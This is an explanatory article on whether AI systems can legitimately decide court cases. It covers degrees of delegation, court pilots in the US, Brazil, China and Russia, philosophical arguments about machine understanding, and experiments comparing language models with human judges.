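# Can an AI judge legitimately decide a case whose consequences it may not understand?

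## What is an AI judge, and what do courts let machines do today?

An AI judge is an artificial intelligence system whose output is the binding ruling in a legal case, or becomes binding without real reconsideration by a human. Courts in several countries already use AI to search case law, summarise files and write first drafts of judgments, but the officials who run those courts maintain that human judges still decide. Whether a court could legitimately leave the ruling to a machine is a legal, philosophical and technical question. One difficulty is that the machine may not understand how its ruling will affect the people it binds. Another is that the human officer who has to carry out the ruling may have no power to change it.

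A judge's work is adjudication, which means giving a binding decision on a dispute, with reasons, as a third party authorised by law. A mediator is also a third party but cannot impose a decision. A landlord who locks out a tenant settles their dispute in practice, but he is a party to it and has no authority to decide it.

Language models have revived the question. A language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous body of writing, that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It can summarize a case file or produce text in the form of a judgment. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares court AI in Brazil, China and the United States and describes two properties of these models that matter for judging. They choose words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. They also produce "hallucinations", statements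 that sound plausible but are false or legally unsound. Both properties cause difficulties in court, where two people with the same facts expect the same answer.

### Four degrees of delegation

"Using AI in court" covers very different arrangements, and much of the confusion in the public debate comes from running them together. It helps to sort them by who holds the power to settle the case:

1. The machine informs. It finds precedents, summarises the file or predicts an outcome, and a judge decides.
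2. The machine drafts. It writes an order or a judgment, and a judge edits it, signs it or throws it away.
3. The machine decides subject to review. Its ruling takes effect unless a human with the power to change it steps in.
4. The machine decides, and no officer can change the result.

Informing and drafting count as decision support because a human still decides. The line between drafting and deciding needs the most attention because it depends on what the judge does with the draft. If she signs every draft unread, the machine is in effect an AI judge, although the law will still treat her as the author.

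Suppose a tenant owes 2,400 in rent, and the landlord asks the court for an eviction. The statute lets the court suspend an eviction whose effects would be "out of proportion to the debt". According to a note attached to one of the tenant's forms, the tenant's daughter is halfway through treatment at a nearby hospital. The AI judge orders the eviction. The order goes to a bailiff, who has no power to refuse it.

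If the machine had only informed a human judge, it might have given her a summary that listed the missed payments and the total but left out the note. She may then have decided the case without ever hearing of the hospital. So even the mildest degree of delegation can settle a case, and the four degrees measure formal power, which is not the same as influence. If the machine had drafted the order, the judge would have started with a finished eviction order and needed a reason to depart from it. If the machine had made a reviewable ruling, somebody would have had to ask for the review, most likely a tenant with a sick child and a few days to find a lawyer. The kind of review also matters, because a human judge decides the case afresh in a full rehearing, while a narrower appeal only checks the ruling for errors. In the case described above, the machine has made the ruling itself, no review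 is available, and the bailiff is already at the door.

Courts have long relied on enforcing officers, such as bailiffs, sheriffs and court clerks, who carry out rulings and have no power to reconsider them. But when a human judge made the ruling, a tenant who thinks something was missed can go back to that judge, who has a power of override, the power to replace or halt a ruling. Final machine decision removes that override, and the bailiff still has no power to reconsider the ruling.

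The words "out of proportion to the debt" make the case hard. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit or a statute that ordered eviction whenever arrears passed 2,000, fixes the result once the facts are known. A standard uses words such as "reasonable" or "proportionate", which leave a judgment to be made. The eviction statute in this case contains a standard. It also gives the court discretion, meaning a choice between lawful outcomes, because the court may suspend the eviction or let it go ahead. To apply the standard, the court must compare the debt with what the eviction would do to this household, and the only sign of that effect in the file is a note that a careless reader might skip.

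People who argue about whether a ruling is legitimate often mean different things by the word. A ruling is legally legitimate if it comes from a body and a procedure that the law authorises. If the legislature has never allowed a machine to order evictions, a machine's eviction order fails this test, however wise it may be. Perceived legitimacy depends on whether the tenant, the landlord and others in their position accept the ruling as one they ought to obey. Moral legitimacy depends on whether the decider has a justified claim to rule, regardless of whether anyone accepts that claim. A ruling can have one kind of legitimacy without the others. For example, a parliament could authorise an AI judge that nobody trusts, and a popular AI judge might have no good claim to anyone's obedience. Survey evidence that litigants like machine rulings is therefore relevant to perceived legitimacy but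 does not settle whether the rulings are morally legitimate.

Accountability means that someone must explain the ruling, can be made to correct it, and can bear consequences for it. The bailiff in the eviction case is the only human the tenant meets, but he can do none of these things on his own authority.

### Where the machine informs

Most court AI belongs at the first degree. The best figures on individual judges come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a short questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of these, 112 (22.3%) responded. Daniel Linna, who co-led the study, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had surveyed a random sample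 of federal judges on their AI use before.

More than 60% of the judges who responded had used at least one of twelve listed tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. They preferred products built for lawyers, such as the AI search inside the Westlaw legal database, over general chatbots. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents that go on the case record, such as orders and opinions, and only 4.5% used it to "inform decisions".

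Another 1.8% ticked "make decisions", which is two of the 110 judges who answered the question. The questionnaire did not explain the option, so the two may have meant anything from accepting a tool's answer on a narrow point to something much more troubling. Two answers are too few to show that American federal judges hand over rulings to AI.

There are better reasons for caution about the survey. Judges who dislike AI, or who use it and would rather not admit it, may not have responded, and only six appeals judges did. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as use. Fifteen answered "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting that they used one of the listed tools, and three of those fifteen used one weekly. Judges may also not know about all the AI use in their own chambers, and Jaitley and colleagues think they are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to over-report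 it. One respondent said that a law clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write another version. The AI version cited eleven cases, ten of which did not exist. Of the judges surveyed, 20.4% formally prohibit AI in their chambers and 24.1% have no official policy. Still, the answers are consistent enough to place most federal judges who use AI at informing.

State judges' use of AI is harder to measure. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports a San Diego judge's account of a survey of 135 judges in her county. Between 10% and 12% responded, or about fifteen people, and most were unwilling to discuss their use of AI. Several had tried the tools but stopped using them after getting inaccurate information.

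Russia is also using AI to inform judges, but only in pilots, which Igor Krasnov, the president of its Supreme Court, described to the state news agency TASS. According to Life.ru's *Искусственный интеллект начали тестировать в судах более 20 регионов России*, courts in more than 20 regions, including Moscow, are testing AI for searching case law, spotting contradictions in documents and keeping the record of hearings. Specialists are still checking whether the tools are reliable. Krasnov said that it must be possible to check the results and that humans will still weigh the evidence and decide cases. He wants all Russian courts to have such assistants in the medium term, with no date set. Because these are an official's statements about pilots still in progress, they are better evidence of what the court's leadership intends than of what judges will do with the tools.

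Sorting cases also counts as informing, though it can matter a good deal to the litigants. In 2019, Brazil's Supreme Court introduced VICTOR, a system to help decide which appeals it should hear. Ferrari and colleagues explain that VICTOR checked incoming appeals against 28 established themes of general constitutional importance, flagged possible matches and returned "inconclusive" when the result was uncertain. A civil servant always made the final determination.

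### Where the machine drafts

California has the best-documented American trial of an AI clerk. The company Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into an assistant that can write research memos and draft orders. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes how two of the state's largest courts use it. In Riverside County, under a $10,000 agreement, seven attorneys who work for the court on civil and probate matters use it mainly for research memos. The court's chief executive said that it does not draft rulings, so this use counts as informing. Los Angeles County has a contract worth about $314,000 and began its pilot in February 2026. Its use counts as drafting, because six judges and their research attorneys use the tool not only to do research and summarise motions but also to help draft tentative rulings, the provisional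 decisions that parties can still argue against.

It is unclear whether the Los Angeles court has tested AI drafting on live cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the tests are kept separate from live cases and use motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is "several months, if not years, away" from implementing such a tool. But the contract allows testing on live cases. If the spokesperson is right, no draft has yet determined the outcome of a litigant's case.

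Neither court would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about the testing. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document. A tentative ruling that an attorney had lightly edited would presumably be exempt, and because attorneys routinely edit drafts, the requirement may seldom apply. The tenant in the eviction case could receive an order that AI had first drafted, have no way to find out, and so not think to ask whether the AI had processed the note.

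The contract also covers two kinds of criminal motion, those asking the court to exclude evidence and those seeking relief after a conviction. At a luncheon, two senior judges raised the possibility of using the tool on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions and sentences as tainted by racial bias. According to a judge who was present, the tool could generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it advance. That judge worried that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court's executive officer and Learned Hand's founder denied any plan to use it on these petitions, though a court spokesperson confirmed that the contract allows it. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy but has not yet published results. The court says it holds the tool to the standards it applies to human law clerks, but it has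 not explained in detail how it measures them.

In Brazil, AI drafting tools already have official standing. Judges of the Rio de Janeiro state court can ask a system called ASSIS to draft a decision based on the case file and earlier rulings. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, uses Logos to help prepare draft rulings, especially in repetitive, high-volume cases. At the Supreme Court, MARIA drafts summaries and headnotes that the justices edit and approve. On paper, a national resolution of March 2025 limits these tools to drafting by forbidding judges to base a ruling on AI output alone. This account comes from Isabela Ferrari and colleagues. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who sat on the working group that wrote the resolution, so she knows the system firsthand but may be inclined to view it favorably.

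A drafting tool of this kind is in tension with the principle behind it. Under the resolution, judges may not ask generative AI what they should decide, but a draft judgment has to favor one side. Whether a judge follows the rule depends on whether they decide the result before the machine writes it up or take the result from the machine's draft, and the signed document could look the same either way.

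China uses AI drafting on the largest scale. Since 2015 its courts have built the Same Type Case Reference system, which finds comparable past cases for judges, calculates expected sentences and, in some provinces, drafts judgments. The Chinese news outlet 百姓关注 reports in *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) that Shenzhen's courts launched an AI-assisted trial system for civil, administrative and criminal cases in June 2024, and that it has since assisted in more than 600,000 of them. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest, has built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform, and 23 lower courts in 11 provinces are trying it out.

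The Kazakh news agency Kazinform, citing the South China Morning Post, reports in *ИИ вдвое повысил эффективность судей в Китае* that Shenzhen's system covers 85 procedures, from the filing of a claim through the checking of materials and the hearing to the preparation of documents. Officially, the system only assists judges. *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), from the business news outlet 第一财经, reports the standing principle that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility. In *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) reported in November on two meetings about draft rules for AI-assisted trials. The legislators, scholars, lawyers and government officials who attended agreed that the judge must lead while technology assists, and that courts must never pursue efficiency alone. Several wanted concrete measures. One official proposed ethics tests before a system goes live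 and monitoring while it runs, and another wanted a separate chapter listing what courts may never do with AI. On this evidence, Shenzhen's courts use AI for tasks up to and including drafting documents.

It is harder to tell how much judges reconsider a draft, but their caseloads give some indication. Kazinform reports that Shenzhen judges averaged 744 cases each in 2025, compared with 495 the year before and a national average of 354. The Shenzhen court credits the AI system for the increase. It may be right, but a before-and-after comparison in one city cannot rule out other causes, and the figures don't measure the quality of the rulings. Over about 250 working days, 744 cases come to about three a day. Brazilian judges have even heavier caseloads, each closing more than 2,000 cases a year on average, which Ferrari and colleagues put at about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour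 day, that leaves less than an hour per ruling, even before counting the time spent on procedural decisions.

None of this proves that judges sign drafts unread. Many of these cases are nearly identical, and an hour may be plenty for the fortieth dispute over the same bank charge. It may also be enough to read the tenant's whole file, including the attachments. But a judge with eight more rulings to finish and a tidy draft that adds up the arrears correctly has little reason to open the attachments. Officially, courts in Brazil and China use AI to draft rulings, not to decide cases. The workload is the best reason to suspect that AI has in effect decided some of them.

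Some American judges have already signed rulings without properly checking them. Saxena recounts a California appeal, *Campos v. Munoz*, in which the court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had submitted. CalMatters notes that the US Senate has investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over decisions drafted with generative AI that contained serious factual errors. Those errors were visible in the text and somebody caught them, but checking a draft for false statements would not reveal that it had left out a note about a hospital.

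### Reports of machines that decide

No court in these countries appears to have reached the last degree, in which a machine's ruling stands and no officer can change it. Claims that a court has a "robot judge" are common and usually cite Estonia, where a machine supposedly rules on small claims. Estonia's Ministry of Justice has publicly denied that it is developing an AI judge. In private arbitration, the American Arbitration Association now offers an AI arbitrator, but an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, and the tenant in the eviction case never agreed to a machine.

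The most serious candidate for an AI judge is Xiao Zhi ("Little Wisdom"), a system used in the Chinese city of Hangzhou since 2019. It began with simple financial disputes and now analyses filings, summarises the points in dispute, evaluates evidence and drafts documents. In one much-publicised case, the court used it to hear and resolve a dispute in under 30 minutes. Ferrari and colleagues write that it can also "decide" disputes over online sales, product liability and copyright. If that is accurate, Hangzhou lets a machine decide cases subject to review, since human judges in some settings may depart from the system's rulings if they explain why in writing.

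The claim deserves caution because Ferrari and colleagues take it from another law review article, and they acknowledge that their account of China, unlike their account of Brazil, rests on public documents and secondary literature. They also find it unclear how far AI shapes Chinese decisions overall and whether litigants can object to its use. A 30-minute hearing would be quick, but a human judge with a good draft could manage it. The national court's insistence that judges lead is evidence against the claim, though a policy statement is weak evidence of what happens in a particular courtroom. There is good evidence that AI is used for drafting in Hangzhou, and it may also decide cases there subject to review, but that is unconfirmed.

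## What would it mean for a judge to understand the consequences of a ruling?

The AI judge in the eviction case had a note about a child's hospital treatment in its file and ordered the eviction anyway. The natural complaint is that the machine did not understand what it was doing. But "understanding the consequences of a ruling" covers at least four abilities, and a judge, human or machine, can have one without the others:

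- Knowing the legal effect. The order ends the tenant's right to live in the flat, lets the bailiff remove the family and leaves the 2,400 still owing.
- Predicting what the order will do to the parties. The family may move too far from the hospital for the daughter to finish her treatment, and the landlord may never recover the rent.
- Foreseeing the wider effects. Other courts may treat the next sick child the same way, and landlords and tenants may change how they behave.
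- Grasping what the outcome is like for the person who bears it, here a parent who loses a home halfway through a child's treatment.

A very simple program could give the legal effect of the order and no other consequence, because housing law specifies that effect. Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, distinguishes deterministic systems, which apply predefined rules and give the same output for the same input, from probabilistic systems such as language models, which rely on statistical patterns. A probabilistic system trained on what happened to evicted households might forecast missed hospital appointments better than any judge but have no information about the court's power to suspend an order. A housing economist might know what a thousand such orders do to rents without knowing anything about this family. The tenant knows best what losing the flat would be like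 but may not know that the court can suspend the eviction, which might be why the hospital appears in an attached note and not in an argument.

It is harder to tell which of the four subjects a language model understands, because it can write fluently about all of them. If asked about the eviction, a model could state the legal effect, guess how it would disrupt the treatment, discuss how landlords might respond, and write a moving paragraph about being evicted with a sick child. Experiments can measure how well models use such material when they decide cases, but people disagree about whether the moving paragraph shows any understanding of what it describes.

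We also can't tell from the eviction order alone what went wrong, or whether anything did. The machine may have skipped the note. It may have processed the note but wrongly predicted that the treatment would continue from another address. Or it may have predicted the harm correctly and given it less weight than the debt. A human judge who fully understood the consequences could have done the same, and the tenant's complaint would then be about the judge's values.

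### When the law makes consequences relevant

Judges do not need all four abilities in every case. If a fixed rule requires eviction for any arrears above 2,000, for example, the legislature has already decided that the effect on the household does not count. A judge who refused the order out of pity would be disobeying the law. Lawyers use the term formalism for following the stated rule regardless of sympathy or the result in the case. A formalist judge has to know the legal effect of her order, but she can leave its other consequences to the legislature.

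The actual statute gives a judge no such option, because it makes proportionality the test. Courts apply a similar test in human rights law when they ask whether a measure does more harm than its purpose can justify. Such a test requires the judge to predict what will happen to the parties. It arguably also requires some sense of how bad the predicted event would be, since a missed check-up and an interrupted course of treatment can look alike in a list of appointments.

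Some decisions are inherently about the future. Judicial Power Project's *Past, Present and Future* contrasts applying the law to past events with sentencing or making an award in a civil case, which are forward-looking practical judgments. Bail is an even clearer case, because the judge must decide whether to jail someone before trial based on what that person would do if released.

Consequences can also matter when a rule is unclear. In *Courts and expertise*, Cserne defines a consequence-based argument as one in which a judge defends her choice among plausible interpretations of a rule on the ground that it will lead to better consequences than the alternatives. Suppose the landlord's lawyer argues that the statute covers only effects on the tenant who signed the lease, not on the tenant's child. If the wording allows both readings, the judge might reject the lawyer's because it would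 require courts to ignore the effects on children in every eviction.

That argument is about all tenants with children, not just this one. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick thought consequences should enter legal reasoning in just this general form. The core of his theory, as Spaak (2006) sets it out in *Deduction, Legal Reasoning, and the Rule of Law*, is that a rule plus the facts yields a conclusion. The judge must also be willing to use the grounds of today's decision in future cases that are relevantly similar, a requirement called universalizability. Since a judge can restate any ruling as a general rule, she needs a way to choose between candidate rules. MacCormick would have her begin with the text, then look at how each candidate fits with the rest of the law, and turn to consequences only if neither gives an answer. She then compares the consequences of adopting each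 candidate as a general rule. *The Forward-Looking Requirement of Formal Justice* (2015) explains that he valued this reasoning because it helps judges decide the present case on grounds they could accept in later ones.

MacCormick also distinguished a ruling's effects on behaviour from what it implies about the status of that behaviour, and he thought judges should attend mainly to the latter. His example is *Regina v. Dudley & Stephens*, an English case of 1884 about two shipwrecked seamen who killed and ate the cabin boy after about a week without food and water. The defence argued that a man may kill to save his own life. The court refused to accept a principle that might become "the legal cloak for unbridled passion and atrocious crime". On MacCormick's reading, the judges were refusing to give such killings the law's approval, which they could do without predicting whether killings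 at sea would increase.

In the eviction case, a forecast about behaviour would cover, for example, whether landlords will start avoiding families with sick children. The implication for like cases is a matter of logic. If the court weighs the note and still orders the eviction, it has ruled that interrupting a child's treatment is proportionate to a debt of 2,400, and it must rule the same way for the next family in that position. Because such implications follow from the ruling and the facts, a system could be good at working them out but very bad at forecasting what landlords will do.

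Spaak doubts that judges care mainly about implications. In *London Tramways* (1898), Lord Halsbury defended a strict doctrine of precedent by pointing to the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting parties reargue every question. Spaak reads this, probably rightly, as a forecast about litigants and business. If judges rely on such forecasts, they need evidence about how people behave, which neither a judge nor a machine can get from statutes alone.

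Spaak also asks judges for something close to an understanding of what an outcome is like. He borrows three stages of universalization from the philosopher John Mackie. At the lowest stage, the judge applies the rule consistently. At the next, she imagines herself in the other person's physical, mental and economic position, and at the highest she imagines having that person's convictions and ideals as well. Spaak thinks consistency is enough in easy cases, but in hard ones the judge ought to imagine herself in the other person's position. He thinks it would be unreasonable to ask her to reach the highest stage.

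In the eviction case, the judge would ask whether she could accept her ruling if she were the tenant with the arrears and the sick child, and also if she were the landlord. A machine could do a version of this by swapping the parties' characteristics and checking whether the ruling stays the same. That would expose some kinds of favouritism, but it would only check consistency, and Spaak thinks hard cases need more than that.

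### Symbols, meanings and reasons

The best-known argument that a program cannot understand anything is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes. The people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer is in the same position, because it too handles symbols by their form alone. If he is right, the AI judge processed the word "hospital" in the tenant's note without understanding it.

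Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes a different argument and calls the Chinese room "completely irrelevant" to it. He is willing to assume that machines fully understand the words of their judgments, decide every case as a good human judge would, and are even conscious. He thinks they would still be unfit to judge because they would decide on the wrong kind of basis.

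Afrouzi's argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a stance, a strategy for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out the future from particles and forces. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict the Dow Jones index's closing figure this way days ahead, while seeing only clouds of particles where humans see brokers and orders. From the intentional stance, an observer treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act on them. Afrouzi adds the syntactical stance, from which an observer predicts future texts from patterns in existing ones. The observer can give extra weight to a particular author's earlier writing, or take account of whether the text is a novel or an email.

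He then imagines two judges, a Martian who uses only the physical stance and a "syntax monster" who uses only the syntactical stance. Each can predict, word for word, the judgment that a human judge would have written. Suppose the judgment orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian could only reply that the arrangement of particles would have led a human court's printer to print this order. The monster could only reply that certain characters regularly occur in certain texts. Neither reply is the right sort of answer, because Tom wanted to know why he ought to pay. Similarly, if a human judge explained a harsh sentence by saying that she had missed lunch, her explanation might be true, but she would not be trying to justify the sentence.

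Taking the intentional stance and saying that the monster "believes" Tom owes the money is no evidence that it has beliefs or desires, since people can describe a thermostat in those terms too. Afrouzi is concerned with the stance from which the monster itself decides, and by stipulation it has only one.

Afrouzi claims that every data-driven AI system is in the monster's position, however advanced it becomes. In his view, such a system "decides" a case only metaphorically, since it predicts which outcome humans would regard as correct. The eviction order might contain a flawless paragraph weighing the hospital treatment against the arrears, but correlations would have produced both, so the order would not be based on that paragraph. He accepts machines in some other roles. The monster could replace an economist who writes daily market forecasts, for example, because forecasts rest on causes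 and correlations anyway and nobody expects them to justify anything.

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that an AI judge need only give reasons that support its decision, not explain how it reached it. If those reasons are persuasive, he sees little basis for preferring a human judge. Afrouzi answers that an onlooker could find supporting reasons even for a decision that was based on the arrangement of the planets. He adds that many cases have no single right answer in advance, so whether the outcome is right depends partly on the process that produced it.

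A better reply to both Searle and Afrouzi is that a system shows understanding by how it responds to many variations of a case. A tester could change the note so that the treatment ended last month, cut the debt to 200, move the hospital to another city, or bury the note among twenty irrelevant forms, and see whether the ruling changes. The tester could also ask what would happen if the eviction waited six weeks. If the answers change when a relevant fact changes, and otherwise stay the same, the system is tracking what a judge who understood the case would track. Law teachers test whether students understand proportionality in much the same way, without knowing how the students' brains produce the answers.

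On this view, saying "it is only correlation" describes the machine at too low a level, just as saying "it is only neurons firing" would for a judge. Afrouzi anticipates this comparison and replies that neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, while the statistical process is already the machine's higher level, the counterpart of human reasoning. He adds that human reasoning, unlike an algorithm, does not reduce to the physical processes beneath it.

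This is the weakest part of his case, because it assumes what the other side disputes. A procedure that a system learned from statistical patterns in old judgments might still amount to applying a rule. Law students learn proportionality from old judgments too. The claim that AI only predicts what humans would say is also too broad. Developers now train some models partly by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, where an answer can be right even if most people would have got it wrong.

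Even if Afrouzi's argument succeeds, it concerns the basis of a judge's decision rather than her understanding of its consequences. His standard for human judges is very low. A judge meets it if the basis of her decision includes a rule, a precedent or some other value, and he allows that mechanical rule-following is enough. He even says that a tyrant's whim would meet it. So a human judge who never opened the tenant's attachments could have the right kind of basis and no idea what her order would do. Juries are a harder case for him because they deliver verdicts without reasons. He calls that objection powerful, sketches several answers and admits that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

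The appeal to ability also has limits. A system that handles a hundred versions of the eviction case may fail on the next because of a detail that no tester thought to change. Correct answers also wouldn't show that the system has experiences or can imagine anyone else's. That gap matters little for legal effects, predictions and wider effects, where a court needs the system to perform well, but it matters a great deal for grasping what an outcome is like, if that means more than describing it accurately. Searle's argument keeps most of its force there, though whether a legitimate ruling needs that kind of grasp is a separate dispute.

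### Do human judges pass the test?

Bail is a good test of how well judges predict, because the prediction is narrow and court records show whether it came true, at least for defendants whom judges release. In New York City, judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, consider this hard even for experienced judges, because people in general are bad at reasoning about probabilities and drawing inferences.

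In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to do the same job, using a large set of New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They gave it only information that the judges had at the bail hearing. The algorithm estimates each defendant's risk using gradient boosted decision trees, a long series of simple yes-or-no sorting procedures, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the ones before it.

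Comparing the algorithm with the judges was the difficult part because the records show whether a defendant came back to court only if the judge released him. Nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done. A judge might jail someone because of something she noticed in the courtroom that wasn't in the data. If the algorithm rated him as safe, a simple comparison would count her good decision as a mistake.

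In the data Kleinberg and colleagues used, cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and have the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail until the share jailed matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare how many of the people still free failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge did.

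In one simulation, the algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, which is what New York judges were supposed to predict. These figures are the upper ends of simulated results, and no court released anyone on the algorithm's advice to produce them. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that judges may care about things the algorithm was not predicting, such as violent crime or racial inequality, so a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a different aim.

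Later work still found errors. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. That figure is a minimum, so some of the other 80% may make them too.

An algorithm does not necessarily predict better than a judge. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and US courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, the tool's predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

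A good prediction tool can also go out of date when the law changes. In April 2019, New York City was preparing a new tool that scores defendants on a 25-point scale, using eight factors, to recommend whether to release them. That month, state lawmakers passed a bail law that required judges to release defendants without bail for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* reports that the researchers had to check whether the tool's predictions still held, and said they did after slight adjustments. Better prediction cannot settle whether differences between racial and ethnic groups are acceptable. The researchers projected that the tool would recommend release without conditions for 86.7% of Black defendants, 89.7% of Hispanic defendants and 90.7% of white defendants.

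Predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date is a small part of understanding the consequences of a bail decision. The algorithm in the study by Kleinberg and colleagues does not estimate whether two weeks in jail would make him lose his job or what would happen to his children. A judge could ask him about these things, but a flight-risk score would give her no reason to.

Human judges have an advantage in understanding what an outcome is like. A judge has lived in a home and has probably sat in a hospital waiting room, and she can draw on both when she reads the tenant's note. But a judge who has never been behind on rent may badly misjudge what eviction means to someone who is. Sympathy can also follow stereotypes. Lopes describes research in which implicit biases affected how judges set bail, assessed witnesses and chose sentences. She rejects the conclusion that courts might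 as well replace biased human judges with AI, partly because AI systems have their own errors and biases, which can be hard to detect.

Judges' predictions would improve more with experience if they found out what followed from their rulings, but they learn little of this through ordinary court procedure. A judge can see her mistake when a defendant she released misses a hearing, but not when she jails one who would have turned up, so she can jail too many people and go on believing that she is right. Evictions have a similar bias. If she suspends the order and the tenant falls further behind, the landlord will be back in court. If she orders the eviction, the bailiff reports that the flat is empty, the court closes the file, and nobody tells her whether the daughter finished her treatment. She might learn from an appeal that she got the law wrong, but she would not learn from it what happened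 to the family.

An AI judge trained on those files would have the same gap. It could learn what judges ordered in thousands of evictions and the reasons they gave, but not what happened to the families. To teach it that, someone would have to match the court's records with those of hospitals, schools and housing offices.

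## What do tests show about how AI systems decide cases?

Researchers have begun to test how language models rule on cases. Several of the experiments reuse cases that human judges had already decided, in court or in an earlier experiment, so the researchers can compare the models' rulings with the judges'.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave a simulated appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They took the design from Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, whose version used a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Thirty-one US federal judges and a group of law students had already decided the appeal under the same conditions. Nancy Rapoport, who, with a federal judge, wrote about the study, explains that the model and the judges worked from the same packet, which contained the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's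 opinion and the statute. Each had to uphold or overturn the lower court's decision.

The packet came in four versions. The defendant came across as sympathetic in two and unsympathetic in the other two. Within each pair, the lower court's decision agreed with precedent in one version and conflicted with it in the other. This 2 x 2 design lets researchers separate the effect of sympathy from the effect of precedent. A judge who cares only about precedent will uphold the decision when it agrees with precedent and overturn it when it doesn't, however sympathetic the defendant is.

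GPT-4o behaved much like that judge, and so did the students. By contrast, the portrayal of the defendant influenced the federal judges, and precedent mattered less. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model rule more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would decide and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

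GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. Posner and Saran ask whether that made it a better judge or a worse one, and they point out that most people would not consider the students qualified to judge at all. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, Posner and Saran argue that experienced judges may know when strict adherence to precedent would be unjust. Sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні* quotes them as calling the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when applying it literally would have morally, socially or politically bad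 results.

Probably not, but students lack many things besides a willingness to bend the law. The experiment shows that judges and students ruled differently, but it didn't measure whose rulings were better. A likeable defendant is not an obvious reason to change a ruling on whether a lower court got the law right. The judges' sensitivity could have been wisdom or the favouritism that formal rules exist to prevent. There were also only 31 judges, about eight per version, which is a small sample for the human side of the comparison.

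A strict formalist machine would have to weigh the hospital note in the eviction case, because the eviction statute makes the effect on the household part of the legal test. The war crimes appeal was different because the defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question.

### A car accident and two kinds of law

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, is closer to the eviction case because it compares a rule with a standard. It tested a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5, on which state's law governs a car accident, a question Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had earlier put to 61 US federal judges. Each participant played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law.

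The French account *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes how Klerman and Spamann designed the experiment. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a standard that points to the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

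GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. "Correct" here means consistent with the law as Klerman and Spamann had stated it. Posner and Saran warn against attributing the judges' errors to carelessness, since a standard leaves room for discretion and some judges may have used that discretion to avoid a result that seemed wrong to them.

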